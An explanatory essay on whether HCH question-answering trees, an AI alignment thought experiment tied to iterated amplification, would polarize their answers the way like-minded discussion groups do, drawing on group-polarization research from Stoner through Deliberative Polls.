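# Structural differences between HCH question-answering trees and deliberating groups

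## What are an HCH tree and a deliberating group, and what would polarization in a tree mean?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. A person receives a question and may consult a machine while working on it. The machine answers any question as that person would if he could also consult the machine. This forms a tree in which the person at the top passes subquestions to copies of himself, those copies pass smaller ones to further copies, and the answers travel back up.

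Group polarization is the finding in social psychology that people who already lean the same way on an issue tend to lean further that way after discussing it with one another. Brauer and colleagues (1995) give the example of a 1969 experiment in which discussion strengthened French students' initial liking for de Gaulle and dislike of Americans.

An HCH tree consists of copies of a single person, which makes it as like-minded as a group can be, so there is some reason to fear that it would push its answers towards extremes. But the copies do not hold a discussion in any ordinary sense, and the causes of polarization in groups may not apply to them. No published study appears to have measured polarization in an HCH tree. Any answer therefore has to draw on research on HCH and research on group polarization, which developed separately, and infer the connections between them.

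### The definition and its purpose

Christiano (2016), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, calls the person Hugh. Hugh's machine answers a question Q "by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer question Q" with access to the machine. This definition refers to itself, and Christiano's earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, sets out the mathematics for a closely related idea. The machine is a function J from questions to answers, and R[Q, J] is the person's answer to Q when he can call J as often as he likes. J gives his considered judgment if J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every Q, meaning that thinking again with the machine's help returns the answer the machine already gave. Christiano describes this as a reflective equilibrium and uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to argue that at least one such J exists, provided that J may include some randomness.

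The recursion ends if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits only the ones he can't, because the questions then get smaller at each level of the tree. If he instead forwarded every question unchanged, he would create an endless chain of copies without any of them working on the question.

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he then had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and added that it had plenty of problems. *Epistemology of HCH*, a post that sorts how researchers use the idea, describes it as an ideal for how a question-answerer aligned with a given human should behave, and hence as the aim of training schemes such as iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the copies together. The cycle repeats, so each round's model behaves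 like a somewhat deeper tree. If HCH itself tended towards extreme answers, a training scheme could succeed completely at approximating it and still inherit that tendency.

Nobody can build HCH as defined, because it requires perfect imitation and sets no limit on the number of copies. Christiano calls it an "inaccessible ideal" and defined variants that one could build. For a prediction algorithm P, the variant HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Christiano stresses that this differs from P's prediction of HCH, and that HCHᴾ is easier to implement but will generally predict worse. He hoped that such variants would keep to the human's judgment, at least for a human who was "suitably prudent and wise", but said he did not know whether they would. The difference between HCH and its variants matters for studying polarization because an extreme answer from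 HCHᴾ might come from P's prediction errors, whereas in the ideal only Hugh and the shape of the tree can produce one.

Christiano later extended the idea to strong HCH, and the original is now often called weak HCH. In weak HCH, a copy answers once and disappears. In strong HCH, Hugh can hold a dialogue with a copy, and messages can contain pointers to other copies. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on dividing up reasoning, explains that creating a copy and sending it a message become separate acts. Each reply comes with a pointer to the copy's new state, and Hugh can send follow-up messages to that state, or to any earlier one, as often as he likes. These changes greatly expand what the process could compute. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post that ranks training proposals by the hardest class of problems they can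 reach, puts amplification with weak HCH at EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and amplification with strong HCH at R, all the problems a computer can decide given unlimited time. Below, "HCH" means weak HCH.

### One question through three levels

Ought's worked example is the multiplication 351 × 5019, but people have no leanings about multiplication, so a question of town policy serves better here. Suppose someone asks Hugh how much he supports closing Mill Street, where most of the town's shops are, to cars on Saturdays. He must answer on a scale from −5 (firmly against) to +5 (firmly for). Hugh mildly likes the idea and would say +2 without any help.

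In Ought's account each worker has 15 minutes and looks at a workspace with room for the question, for the subquestions he has asked so far with their answers, and for his reply. The root, the node that receives the original question, sees the Mill Street question and nothing else. (A node is one copy of Hugh at work on one question.) He writes two subquestions:

- What happens to shop takings when a town closes its shopping street to cars one day a week?
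- How do people who cannot walk far manage when cars cannot enter a shopping street?

The node that receives the question about takings is also a copy of Hugh, with the same memories and the same mild liking for car-free streets. He can guess that somebody is considering a closure. He does not know which street, that the asker wants a number between −5 and +5, or that another copy is thinking about people who cannot walk far. He asks two subquestions of his own, about which shops depend on customers who park outside and whether drivers or walkers spend more in town over a month.

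At the third level, the questions are small enough to answer directly. The node with the question about spending vaguely remembers a newspaper article about a town that cleared its centre of cars, and writes, "Walkers, I think, because they come more often." The node with the question about parking remembers the same article and writes, "Furniture and garden shops. Cafés hardly at all." Both questions could belong to a retail survey, and neither node ever learns that they concern a street closure or that the other node used the same article.

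The person at the takings node reads the two replies and answers in one sentence that takings hold steady or rise a little, except at shops that sell heavy goods. His sentence drops the words "I think". The person at the node with the question about walking doesn't split it further. He thinks of his mother's shopping trips and answers that most people manage if there is parking at each end of the street.

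Back at the root, Hugh reads two reassuring sentences and writes +4. He cannot see that one of them rests on a single half-remembered article, or how many copies worked on it.

The abstract model treats answers to subquestions as arriving instantly, so waiting for them uses none of the root's 15 minutes. Ought points out that if subquestions took real time, the whole tree would have to fit into those 15 minutes and delegation would gain nothing. Christiano's definition of HCH doesn't include the 15-minute limit or any other time budget, and *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the person a few days for each question. A result about nodes limited to minutes therefore might not hold for a tree whose nodes have days.

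### The group beside it

In the usual small-group experiment, each participant privately rates their view of the same issue on a numerical scale. The participants then discuss that issue in small groups, and each group tries to agree on a joint answer. Afterwards, every member privately rates their view again. Researchers can then compute group polarization, which is the movement of members' own ratings further in the direction they already leaned, and choice shift, which is the difference between the group's joint decision and the average of its members' earlier ratings.

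Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. An earlier working paper on the experiment, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), found that views within the groups became more similar while the division between the two cities widened. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme after deliberation, which suggests that participants had changed their minds rather than just going along with their group. Psychologists have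 several competing explanations for this shift, and each assumes something about how a group works.

The table sets the two arrangements side by side.

| Feature | Discussing group | HCH tree |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Different people with similar leanings | Copies of one person |
| Question | The same for everyone | A different one for most nodes; only the root is sure to see the original |
| Who hears whom | Every member hears the others | A node hears only from the copies it has asked |
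| What passes between them | Arguments, objections, stated positions, tone of voice | A subquestion down, a returned answer up |
| Audience | The other members, in the room | Nobody present; one asker reads the answer |
| Time | One shared session | A separate time budget for each node |
| Afterwards | Members go home with their opinions | A node ends once it has answered |
| What a researcher can record | Joint decision and second private ratings | The root's answer |

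Judging by the row on members, a tree looks more prone to polarization than any group of neighbours in Boulder, but most of the other rows give at least a first reason to expect less of it. Several of these differences are also matters of degree, since committees delegate to subcommittees and some groups deliberate only in writing. HCH is unusual in having all of these features at once and in a pure form, so it is useful to consider them one at a time.

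### How to measure a shift in a tree

The last row of the table makes the whole comparison difficult. Evidence of group polarization comes from asking the same people the same question before and after they talk. In the Mill Street tree, the node that thought about furniture shops was never asked about Saturday closures, so it has no earlier and later opinions on them to compare. In the model, it also stops existing when it returns its answer. The root does have the original question and could write down a first impression before delegating, but committing to +2 on paper may change which subquestions he asks.

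HCH offers a way round this that no group experiment has. Since the process already assumes perfect copies of Hugh, one can give the original question to a further copy and switch the machine off. In the notation above, let u be Hugh's unaided answer, R[Q, no machine], and let r be the root's answer, R[Q, J], both on the same scale with a neutral point at zero. The natural measure of polarization in a tree is then

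D = sign(u) × (r − u),

where sign(u) is +1 if Hugh leans in favour and −1 if he leans against. A positive D means that the tree's answer lies further out on the side where Hugh already stood. On Mill Street u is +2 and r is +4, so D is 2. A Hugh who began at −3 and whose tree answered −4 would have a D of 1. If the tree took him from +2 to −5, D would be −7. The answer is extreme, but the movement is a conversion and does not count as polarization. Where u is exactly zero there is no lean to strengthen and the measure does not apply.

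The closest experimental model is a jury study, *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000). It used over 500 mock juries, drawn from more than 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service, and compared each jury's monetary award with the median award its members had privately favoured before deliberating. The juries' awards were systematically higher. The same comparison is simpler in a tree, because every member is Hugh and the median of the members' earlier views is just Hugh's view. It is also less informative, because jurors can be questioned separately after the verdict, while a tree produces only one number to represent both the group's decision and the member's changed opinion. Choice shift and group polarization, which researchers distinguish, are therefore the same thing in a tree.

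There remains the choice of how long the unaided Hugh may think. If he gets 15 minutes, as the root does, then D mixes the effect of the tree with the effect of sheer quantity of thought, for the tree as a whole has spent an hour or more. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, uses the term "slow judgment" for a view that takes a long time to reach, through chains of reasoning, experiments or talks with experts. Restricted to solitary thinking, slow judgment supplies a second baseline. Let u₁₅ be Hugh's answer after 15 minutes alone and uₗₒₙg his answer after as many hours alone as the tree used in total. The whole movement then splits in two:

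r − u₁₅ = (uₗₒₙg − u₁₅) + (r − uₗₒₙg).

The bracket containing u₁₅ is the change from one person thinking longer, and the other bracket is the change added by the tree's structure. If Hugh alone would reach +3 after a long afternoon, then one of the two points of movement on Mill Street is due to time and one to the tree. This split is a proposal, and no study seems to have measured the two parts. uₗₒₙg is not necessarily the correct answer, since a person thinking alone can still persuade himself of something false.

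An experiment with real workers instead of perfect copies would need to average both u and r over many runs, because people give different ratings on different days. It would also need separate ratings for choosing the questions with a strong lean and for measuring u. If the same ratings served both purposes, some of them would be high by chance, and new ratings would tend to fall back towards the middle, which would hide part of any real polarization.

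### When a stronger answer is a better one

D can be positive even when the tree works correctly. In Christiano's example of successful recursion, someone looks at a chess position and wants to know whether White wins. Unaided, he may think that White looks a little better. With the machine, he can ask whether White still wins after each possible White move, and the copies who receive those questions can ask the same about Black's replies, down to positions that are already checkmate. If every copy judges correctly, the root's answer moves from a slight lean to certainty, the end of the scale, and is right.

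*Epistemology of HCH* mentions the intuition that enlightened judgment should not change without additional information. Taken literally, this would rule out every shift in a tree, because copies of Hugh bring no facts that Hugh lacked. The chess case shows that this is too strict, since all the information was on the board from the start and the tree added the reasoning. A more reasonable requirement is that an answer should grow stronger only as far as the reasons for it do.

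A tree's answer can become more confident partly through learning and partly through error. Suppose Hugh thinks it 60% likely that the closure would raise takings in Mill Street, which is odds of 3 to 2. A node recalls some evidence that Hugh had not considered, which is three times as likely to turn up if takings would rise as if they would not. The odds become 9 to 2, or about 82%, and this increase is justified because Hugh has learned something. Now suppose that another node recalls the same evidence, as happened with the newspaper article, and the node above treats the two replies as independent support. It multiplies the odds by three again and gets 27 to 2, or about 93%. This second increase is an error of the sort that economists call correlation neglect, which means treating reports with one source as if they had several. Someone who saw only the root's answer could not tell how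 much of the total increase came from learning and how much from error.

HCH is stable under further reflection by definition, but that does not make its answers good. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a counterexample, in which Christiano imagines an answer V that leads a person who reads it to answer V to whatever question he has. A machine that always returned V would satisfy J(Q) = R[Q, J] and be worthless. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, but the same reasoning applies to milder ones, and a tree could settle on an overconfident answer that each further consultation confirmed. He also doubted that more thought helps every thinker. A four-year-old with a machine that satisfied the equation would probably say nothing better about political economy than his first reaction, and Christiano claimed only "a good chance" that adults are past the threshold where reflection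 starts to help.

Some evidence could show whether a tree's more extreme answers reflect knowledge. On questions with known answers, one can check whether claims the tree rates at 93% turn out to be true 93% of the time. On contested questions, it is more informative to compare people, as in the Colorado experiment, where Boulder and Colorado Springs moved apart. If an issue has a correct point on the scale, two parties moving away from each other cannot both be getting closer to it. A similar test of HCH would use one tree for Hugh and another for somebody who leans against the closure. If the trees end up further apart than the two people began, at least some of the added extremity is error, unless the two people have different values and there is no single correct point. If the trees end up closer together, a positive D for one of them would be much less worrying.

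### Blocked, changed or disguised

Each explanation of group polarization names a mechanism, and each structural feature of a tree may do one of three things to it.

- **Blocked** means that the mechanism cannot run at all. In a group a loud member can talk over a quiet one; no node can interrupt another, so whatever loudness does to groups it cannot do here.
- **Changed** means that the mechanism runs by another route or with another strength. Members of a group hear arguments that others volunteer, while a node reads only arguments that come in reply to its own subquestions.
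- **Disguised** means that the mechanism runs but the usual measures miss it. The nodes below the root on Mill Street wrote about takings and parking and never rated the closure, so a researcher who looked for shifted opinions among them would find none, even if each reply had tilted a little further towards yes.

A disguised mechanism is the easiest of these to mistake for a good result, because before-and-after ratings would show no change whether the mechanism was blocked or disguised. Only comparing the root's answer with Hugh's unaided answer could distinguish the two cases.

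## What makes discussing groups move to extremes, and when do they not?

Psychologists discovered group polarization while studying risk. In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) asked whether people who decide together become more cautious, become bolder, or settle on the average of what they would have chosen alone. They used twelve everyday situations in which someone had to choose between a safe course and a much riskier one with greater rewards if it succeeded.

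Stoner (1961), in his master's thesis *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, had already compared individual and group answers to questions about risk, using male graduate students of industrial management. According to Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, twelve of the thirteen groups repeatedly shifted towards greater risk-taking. When asked what probability of financial soundness was acceptable, for example, the groups gave unanimous answers that were consistently lower than the median of their members' earlier answers, meaning that they would accept worse odds. The members' private opinions also moved towards risk, so Stoner had found both a choice shift and group polarization, in the terms used above. Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women.

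They called it the "risky shift", and one early explanation was that a group spreads responsibility for a bad outcome over all its members, so each feels freer to gamble. But some questions reliably made groups more cautious, including whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain that might need medical attention. Shared responsibility can't easily account for that, since it should make every group bolder.

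A better explanation is that discussion strengthened the members' existing lean. In Stoner's data, the largest risky shifts occurred on questions where members already leaned strongly towards risk, and there was little or no shift on questions where they started near the middle of the scale. In their 1969 experiment with French students, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions of de Gaulle and of Americans, which involve no gamble. Sunstein lists many other subjects on which groups have shifted, including architecture, judgments of guilt, obscure facts and the attractiveness of people shown in slides.

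The most informative of these experiments compare groups with opposite leans. In one, white Americans who were inclined towards racial prejudice became less willing, after discussion, to blame white racism for the conditions of African Americans in cities, while those who were not so inclined became more willing. In the 2007 Colorado experiment, groups from Boulder and Colorado Springs also moved in opposite directions. If discussion simply made people more liberal, or taught everyone the same facts, both groups in each pair should have moved the same way.

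To illustrate how large a shift to expect, Sunstein imagines six people rating nuclear power on a scale from −5 to +5. Four start at +2, one at +1 and one at +3. He predicts that the group will agree on +3 and that +3 will also be the median of the members' anonymous ratings afterwards. "Extreme" here means only further along the researcher's scale. A move from +2 to +3 might still leave the group moderate by the wider public's standards, and a differently worded question might show a different shift.

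Conformity alone can't explain group polarization, because people who merely conformed to their group would move towards its average and leave that average unchanged. An explanation has to account for why the average moves, and why it moves towards an extreme.

### New arguments from a one-sided pool

In persuasive-arguments theory, a group's argument pool contains all the arguments on an issue that its members could bring to mind. If the members lean one way, most of the arguments in the pool will favour that side. Each member knows only some of these arguments and hears the rest during the discussion. Most of what members hear supports the view they already held, so they come to hold it more strongly.

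As an example, suppose that a person's rating on the Mill Street question is the number of arguments they know for the closure minus the number they know against it. Ann knows three arguments for it (cleaner air, safer streets for children and room for café tables) and one against (traffic will move to the side streets). Ben also knows the arguments about cleaner air and traffic, but his other two arguments for the closure are less noise and space for a market. Both are therefore at +2. When they talk, each learns two new arguments for the closure from the other. Both now know five arguments for and one against, which puts them at +4.

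Carla and David oppose the closure. They too have thought of cleaner air and traffic in the side streets. Carla adds that deliveries will be harder and furniture shops will lose customers. David adds that buses will have to take a longer route and some people cannot walk far. The table shows what happens to the four neighbours in different conversations.

| Who takes part | Arguments for | Arguments against | Rating afterwards |
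|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone, or Ben alone | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Ann and Ben | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Carla alone, or David alone | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Carla and David | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| All four | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Real people don't count arguments like this, because some arguments are much more persuasive than others. Sunstein notes that an argument also persuades more when the speaker sounds confident. People with extreme positions tend to be more confident, so their arguments have an additional advantage.

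Even so, the example shows what the theory predicts. If Ann and Ben had started with the same four arguments, they would have had nothing to teach each other and would have stayed at +2. The shift therefore depends on members knowing different parts of the pool. It should be smaller on issues that people have debated for years, because most members have already heard the arguments on both sides. If somebody offers good new arguments for the other side, the group should move back towards the middle or even cross it. Sunstein reports that experiments have confirmed this last prediction, and that groups also tend to move towards the right answer to a factual question when at least one member knows it.

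Ann makes no obvious mistake in this account. She hears two good points she had missed and gives them some weight, and Sunstein agrees that it is rational to change one's view in response to convincing arguments. Her rating of +4 is misleading only because she heard a biased sample of the arguments, with everything she learned coming from someone who already agreed with her, and she didn't allow for that.

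Sometimes the subject itself favours one side. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, Sunstein says that mock jurors who argued for higher punitive damages seemed to have an automatic "rhetorical advantage" over those who argued for lower ones. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had chosen beforehand. He suggests that people who argue for lower taxes or for harsher sentences for drug offences may have a similar advantage.

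### Learning where the others stand

Social comparison theory explains the same shift without requiring group members to exchange arguments. It assumes that people want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. On many questions, leaning one way looks more admirable than leaning the other. For instance, someone asked about a risky career move may want to be daring, but he can't tell how daring his answer is until he knows what other people have said.

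Suppose three of Hugh's neighbours support the Mill Street closure at +1, +2 and +3, and each likes to think he cares more about clean air than most people do. When they reveal their ratings, the neighbour at +1 finds that he is behind the others and moves up. The neighbour at +3 is already ahead of the others, so he has no reason to come down. The average rises, although nobody has offered an argument. Even three neighbours who all started at +2 might move up if each had assumed he was ahead of the other two.

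This theory predicts that people should shift as soon as they learn one another's positions, before any discussion. Sunstein cites a 1967 experiment by Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt in which participants who only saw the others' positions made a substantial risky shift, about half as large as the shift that discussion produced. But he points out that this doesn't prove the theory. The participants might have treated the others' positions as evidence about the best answer, and moved because they wanted to be correct rather than to look good.

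In his shorter essay, Sunstein treats this kind of evidence as a separate explanation. People who are unsure of a view tend to state it moderately. When they learn that others share it, they become more confident, and their views become more extreme as their confidence grows. He cites a 1996 article by Robert Baron and colleagues, who found in several kinds of experiment that people's views became more extreme simply because they learned that others agreed. If the others all got their view from the same source, gaining much confidence from their agreement is correlation neglect.

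*Deliberative Trouble?* describes another possibility, which combines parts of the other explanations. People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so someone answering alone may give a milder rating than he believes, for fear of seeming extreme. Once others have supported the same side, he feels free to say what he thinks. In that case the discussion changes what he reports more than what he believes. Sunstein found this plausible but knew of no experiment that had tested it directly.

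Other findings are hard to assign to any one explanation. Groups shift more when their members like one another, when they see themselves as part of a shared group, such as Republicans or lawyers, and when there is a rival group. They shift less when the members sit further apart. Social comparison could explain why friendly groups shift more, because people care more about the good opinion of friends than of strangers. But friends also disagree less often, so fewer opposing arguments come up, which could also explain the larger shift.

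### Is comparison needed at all?

By the late 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether arguments alone could account for group polarization. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur thought they could, and had run several studies to support this. In 1977, G. Sanders and R. S. Baron replied that social comparison was also involved. In their view, the wish to compare well with others motivates people to shift, and persuasive arguments make it easier for them to do so.

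Burnstein and Vinokur answered in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, where they reviewed the literature and concluded that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. On their view, groups can shift without it, and people who compare their positions but have no arguments to consider may not shift at all.

Teger and Pruitt's experiment seems to count against the second of these claims, since its participants shifted without any discussion. One possible reply is that people can supply arguments for themselves. Someone who learns that the others are all at +4 may wonder why and think of new reasons. Burnstein and Vinokur ended their article by speculating about how their theory might apply when few arguments are available. But the theory is harder to test if it includes arguments that people think of silently,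 because researchers can't easily observe them.

Other evidence suggests that reaching agreement doesn't by itself move a group to an extreme. In an experiment with 360 undergraduates, reported in *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, groups that had to reach a consensus without discussion averaged their members' views, whereas groups that held a discussion moved substantially towards risk.

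Vinokur and Burnstein compared the theories more directly in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. In earlier experiments, most members of each group had favoured the same side, so both theories predicted the same outward shift. Vinokur and Burnstein instead created groups with two subgroups of similar size, each favouring a different side. Social comparison theory predicts that the gap between the subgroups will grow, presumably because members compare themselves with those who share their values. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the gap will shrink, because each subgroup hears new arguments for the other side. The gap also closes in the last row of the table above, where all four neighbours end at 0.

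In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, Vinokur and Burnstein found that discussion greatly narrowed the gap between subgroups. They also found the usual group polarization, but it was small in comparison. Both can happen at once because the gap is the difference between the subgroups, while polarization is a shift in the whole group's average. For example, if two subgroups of equal size start at +4 and 0, the group's average is +2. If everyone ends at +3, the gap has closed and the average has moved further in the direction the group already leaned.

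These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that social comparison always drives people apart. They are weaker evidence that arguments alone explain the results, because ordinary pressure to agree would also bring two subgroups together. Vinokur and Burnstein also found that the subgroups converged more on less popular topics than on popular ones. This helps to separate the two explanations because it fits persuasive-arguments theory, since people are less likely to have heard the other side's arguments on an obscure topic.

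Sunstein describes a similar pattern in a study of opposed subgroups. The subgroups' views moved furthest towards the middle on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and least on prominent public questions, such as whether capital punishment is justified. Matters of taste, such as whether basketball is better than football, fell in between. But people tend to hold views on capital punishment more firmly than views on the elevation of Sodom, and firm views are harder to move by any means. The pattern therefore supports persuasive-arguments theory but does not rule out some role for social pressure.

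Later evidence mostly points the same way. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany, on accepting risks, estimating probabilities and choosing negotiating positions. Almost all of them found group polarization, and together they gave somewhat more support to persuasive-arguments theory than to social comparison theory. But Sunstein cites a 1997 study by the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui in which social influence explained the results and persuasive arguments did not. Participants decided in teams how much money to give up for the sake of fairness. There may be few new arguments to discover about such a decision, but making a selfish choice in front of a teammate can be embarrassing.

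Sunstein, drawing partly on Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, concludes that researchers have found good support for both explanations. The evidence above suggests that their relative importance depends on the task. Arguments probably matter more when members have many new ones to offer each other, while comparison probably matters more when there is little to say but members have much to gain by looking good. Removing one mechanism from a group would therefore reduce polarization without necessarily ending it.

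### Groups that do not polarize

Most of the experiments described so far used small groups of students or of people who already agreed, and they may exaggerate how often deliberation leads to extremes. The largest body of contrary evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how the organisers first survey a random, representative sample of citizens, then give them carefully balanced information and bring them together in small groups for structured discussions. Participants can also question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey the participants again.

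Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, analysed 21 of these polls. They treated each small group's views on each issue as a separate case, giving 2,601 cases. They placed attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Their measure of polarization, P, has the same form as D, but with the group's average before discussion in place of Hugh's unaided answer, and its average after discussion in place of the tree's answer. They call a negative P "moderation".

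They found no routine or strong polarization, and only a slight tendency towards moderation. This counts against any claim that discussion generally pushes groups to extremes. The groups' mixed membership doesn't fully explain the result, because Sunstein expects polarization even in groups whose members disagree, as long as the group as a whole leans one way.

The usual explanation is that the design of a Deliberative Poll prevents polarization. The balanced materials and competing experts supply arguments that the group might not have produced itself, and moderators help keep the discussion open to everyone. Sunstein was already confident in 2000 that this "distinctive setting" accounted for the result. This explanation fits well with persuasive-arguments theory, because participants who receive the arguments on both sides no longer depend on a one-sided pool. But Deliberative Polls differ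 from the classic experiments in several other ways, including that participants don't have to reach a joint decision. This makes it hard to say how much any one feature contributes, although Luskin and colleagues report that the amount of polarization depended on how the deliberation was designed.

They also offer a subtler explanation, which affects how to interpret P. Suppose each group has a view it would reach after unlimited information and thought, and good deliberation moves it toward that view. Whether this movement counts as polarization depends on where the group started. For example, suppose two groups would both end up at 0.65. One has spent years hearing only from people who agree with it, and starts at 0.75. Deliberation takes it to 0.70, so its P is −0.05. The other has never paid much attention to the issue and starts at 0.55. Deliberation takes it to 0.60, so its P is +0.05.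 Both groups have moved closer to their fully considered view, but the first appears to have moderated and the second to have polarized, and their average P is zero.

Luskin and colleagues think something like this explains their results. If the forces that push people's everyday opinions outwards are slightly stronger than those that keep them near the middle, then deliberation that corrects for both will produce slight moderation on average. An average close to zero shows that outward and inward movements roughly balanced across the groups, not that each group stayed still. Since nobody can observe a group's fully considered view, the polls can't directly confirm that the movements were improvements.

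Luskin and colleagues warn against treating everyday conversation and organised deliberation as the same. They argue that most political conversations are between people who are alike, know little about the issue and avoid the points on which they disagree. Their findings therefore don't contradict the Colorado experiment, in which the groups came from one-sided cities. Together, the results suggest that polarization is common in like-minded groups left to themselves and uncommon in mixed groups that receive balanced information.

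### Group polarization and the gap between camps

Group polarization happens within a single group, and its members typically become more alike, so Sunstein calls the standard term "somewhat misleading". In everyday speech, "polarization" usually means that two political camps are moving further apart.

Group polarization can push camps apart. If Ann and Ben talk only to each other, and Carla and David do the same, the two pairs move from +2 and −2 to +4 and −4, and the gap between them grows from 4 points to 8. But this happens only because the pairs started on opposite sides. Two groups that both lean towards the closure can each become more enthusiastic without moving apart. A group can also polarize while the camps inside it come together, as in the earlier example of subgroups at +4 and 0.

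It therefore matters which of the two a study measured. Hewitt and colleagues looked at 65 policy proposals from four American Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans on these proposals fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is evidence that deliberation can bring camps closer together, as it did in Vinokur and Burnstein's split groups. It doesn't show whether the small groups in those four polls became more or less extreme, which Luskin and colleagues examined in their 21 groups.

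### What each mechanism needs

The explanations above make different demands on a group, and a tree may meet some of them and not others.

- **Persuasive arguments.** The argument pool must favour one side, each person must know only part of it, and the missing arguments must have some way of reaching him. The effect weakens if an outside source supplies enough arguments for the other side.
- **Social comparison.** People must learn where others stand on the question they are answering themselves. They must also see one direction as more admirable and care how they compare. An audience may not be strictly necessary, since people want to look good in their own eyes too.
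- **Confidence from agreement.** People must be less than certain at the start, learn that others agree with them, and treat that agreement as evidence.
- **Release from caution.** People must begin by giving milder answers than they believe, and then see signs that a stronger answer would be acceptable.
- **Repeated expression.** People must have occasion to state their view several times, which Brauer and colleagues found to make it more extreme.
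- **The decision rule.** A joint decision can shift even if no member changes his mind, provided that the rule for reaching it favours one end of the scale. A requirement of unanimity, for example, can favour the most extreme members if they are also the most stubborn.

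## Can copies of one person polarize each other?

According to persuasive-arguments theory, groups polarize because some members have arguments that others lack. Every copy of Hugh in an HCH tree has the same memories, so it is hard to see what new argument one copy could give another. The copies may therefore not polarize, even though like-minded groups are the ones that do and the copies agree with one another more closely than the members of any human group.

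Hugh knows more than he can bring to mind in 15 minutes, which resolves this puzzle. A copy who receives a question thinks of only a few of the relevant things he has heard, and a second copy may think of others. The two never talk to each other, but if the same node has asked both, the Hugh at that node reads both answers, which may include points that had not occurred to him.

### Arguments that only some members have in mind

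The arguments that Ann and Ben learned from each other were partially shared, Burnstein and Vinokur's term for arguments that some members of a group have in mind and others don't.

*Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) formalizes the theory. Each person holds a small network of arguments, with links showing which arguments support or attack others, and a discussion gives everyone the union of all the networks. If the networks are identical, the union contains nothing new, so the theory predicts no shift among copies who all recall the same arguments, however strongly they agree.

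In the usual laboratory test, which Proietti also summarises, participants write down arguments for and against a risky choice, the researchers circulate these, and everyone then states their preference again. He reports that polarization requires people to share arguments, but that meeting face to face doesn't increase it. The mechanism can therefore work through text alone, which is all that nodes exchange.

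The key factor is whether the text is new to its reader. In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) had people rate arguments for validity and for novelty, meaning how unlikely someone was to have already considered them. Arguments that were both valid and novel seemed more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious, or novel but invalid. When participants then read samples of valid arguments, their attitudes moved in the direction that the novel ones supported.

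Arguments between copies of Hugh easily meet the validity requirement, since the copies share one standard for what counts as a good argument. It's less clear that the arguments are novel. A point that Hugh knew last year but didn't think of today is new to his current train of thought, but it probably surprises him less than something he has never heard. The experiments used arguments from other people, so they don't show how persuasive people find their own forgotten arguments. If these are less persuasive, copies will shift less than strangers who exchange the same number of arguments.

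The evidence that unfamiliar arguments persuade more than familiar ones is also less uniform than the 1978 result suggests. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a simulated discussion among language-model agents, some of which were told that they would find it easier to agree with arguments they had not heard before. The instruction changed the group's shift by 0.19 points, and the researchers could not establish the increase in polarization that the theory predicts. An instruction to a language model is a weak stand-in for the effect of novelty on a person, but the result is a reason not to treat this mechanism as certain.

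### Nine arguments, recalled three at a time

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) explains that, in Burnstein and Vinokur's account, people lean one way because they have more arguments for that side, so they also have more arguments for that side to exchange. In an HCH tree, those extra arguments come from Hugh himself.

Suppose that Hugh, given unlimited time, could think of nine arguments about closing Mill Street, six for it and three against. A copy with 15 minutes recalls three of the nine, and each argument is equally likely to come up. As with Ann and Ben, his rating is the number of arguments for the closure minus the number against. (This count replaces the +2 that Hugh gave when he first met the question.)

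On average a copy recalls two arguments for the closure and one against, which puts him at +1. Individual copies vary. There are 84 ways to choose three arguments from nine, and they divide as follows:

- 45 contain two arguments for and one against, so 54% of copies are at +1.
- 20 contain three arguments for, so 24% are at +3.
- 18 contain one argument for and two against, so 21% are at −1.
- One contains all three arguments against, so about 1% are at −3.

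Almost a quarter of the copies would therefore come out against the closure, although all of them are the same man.

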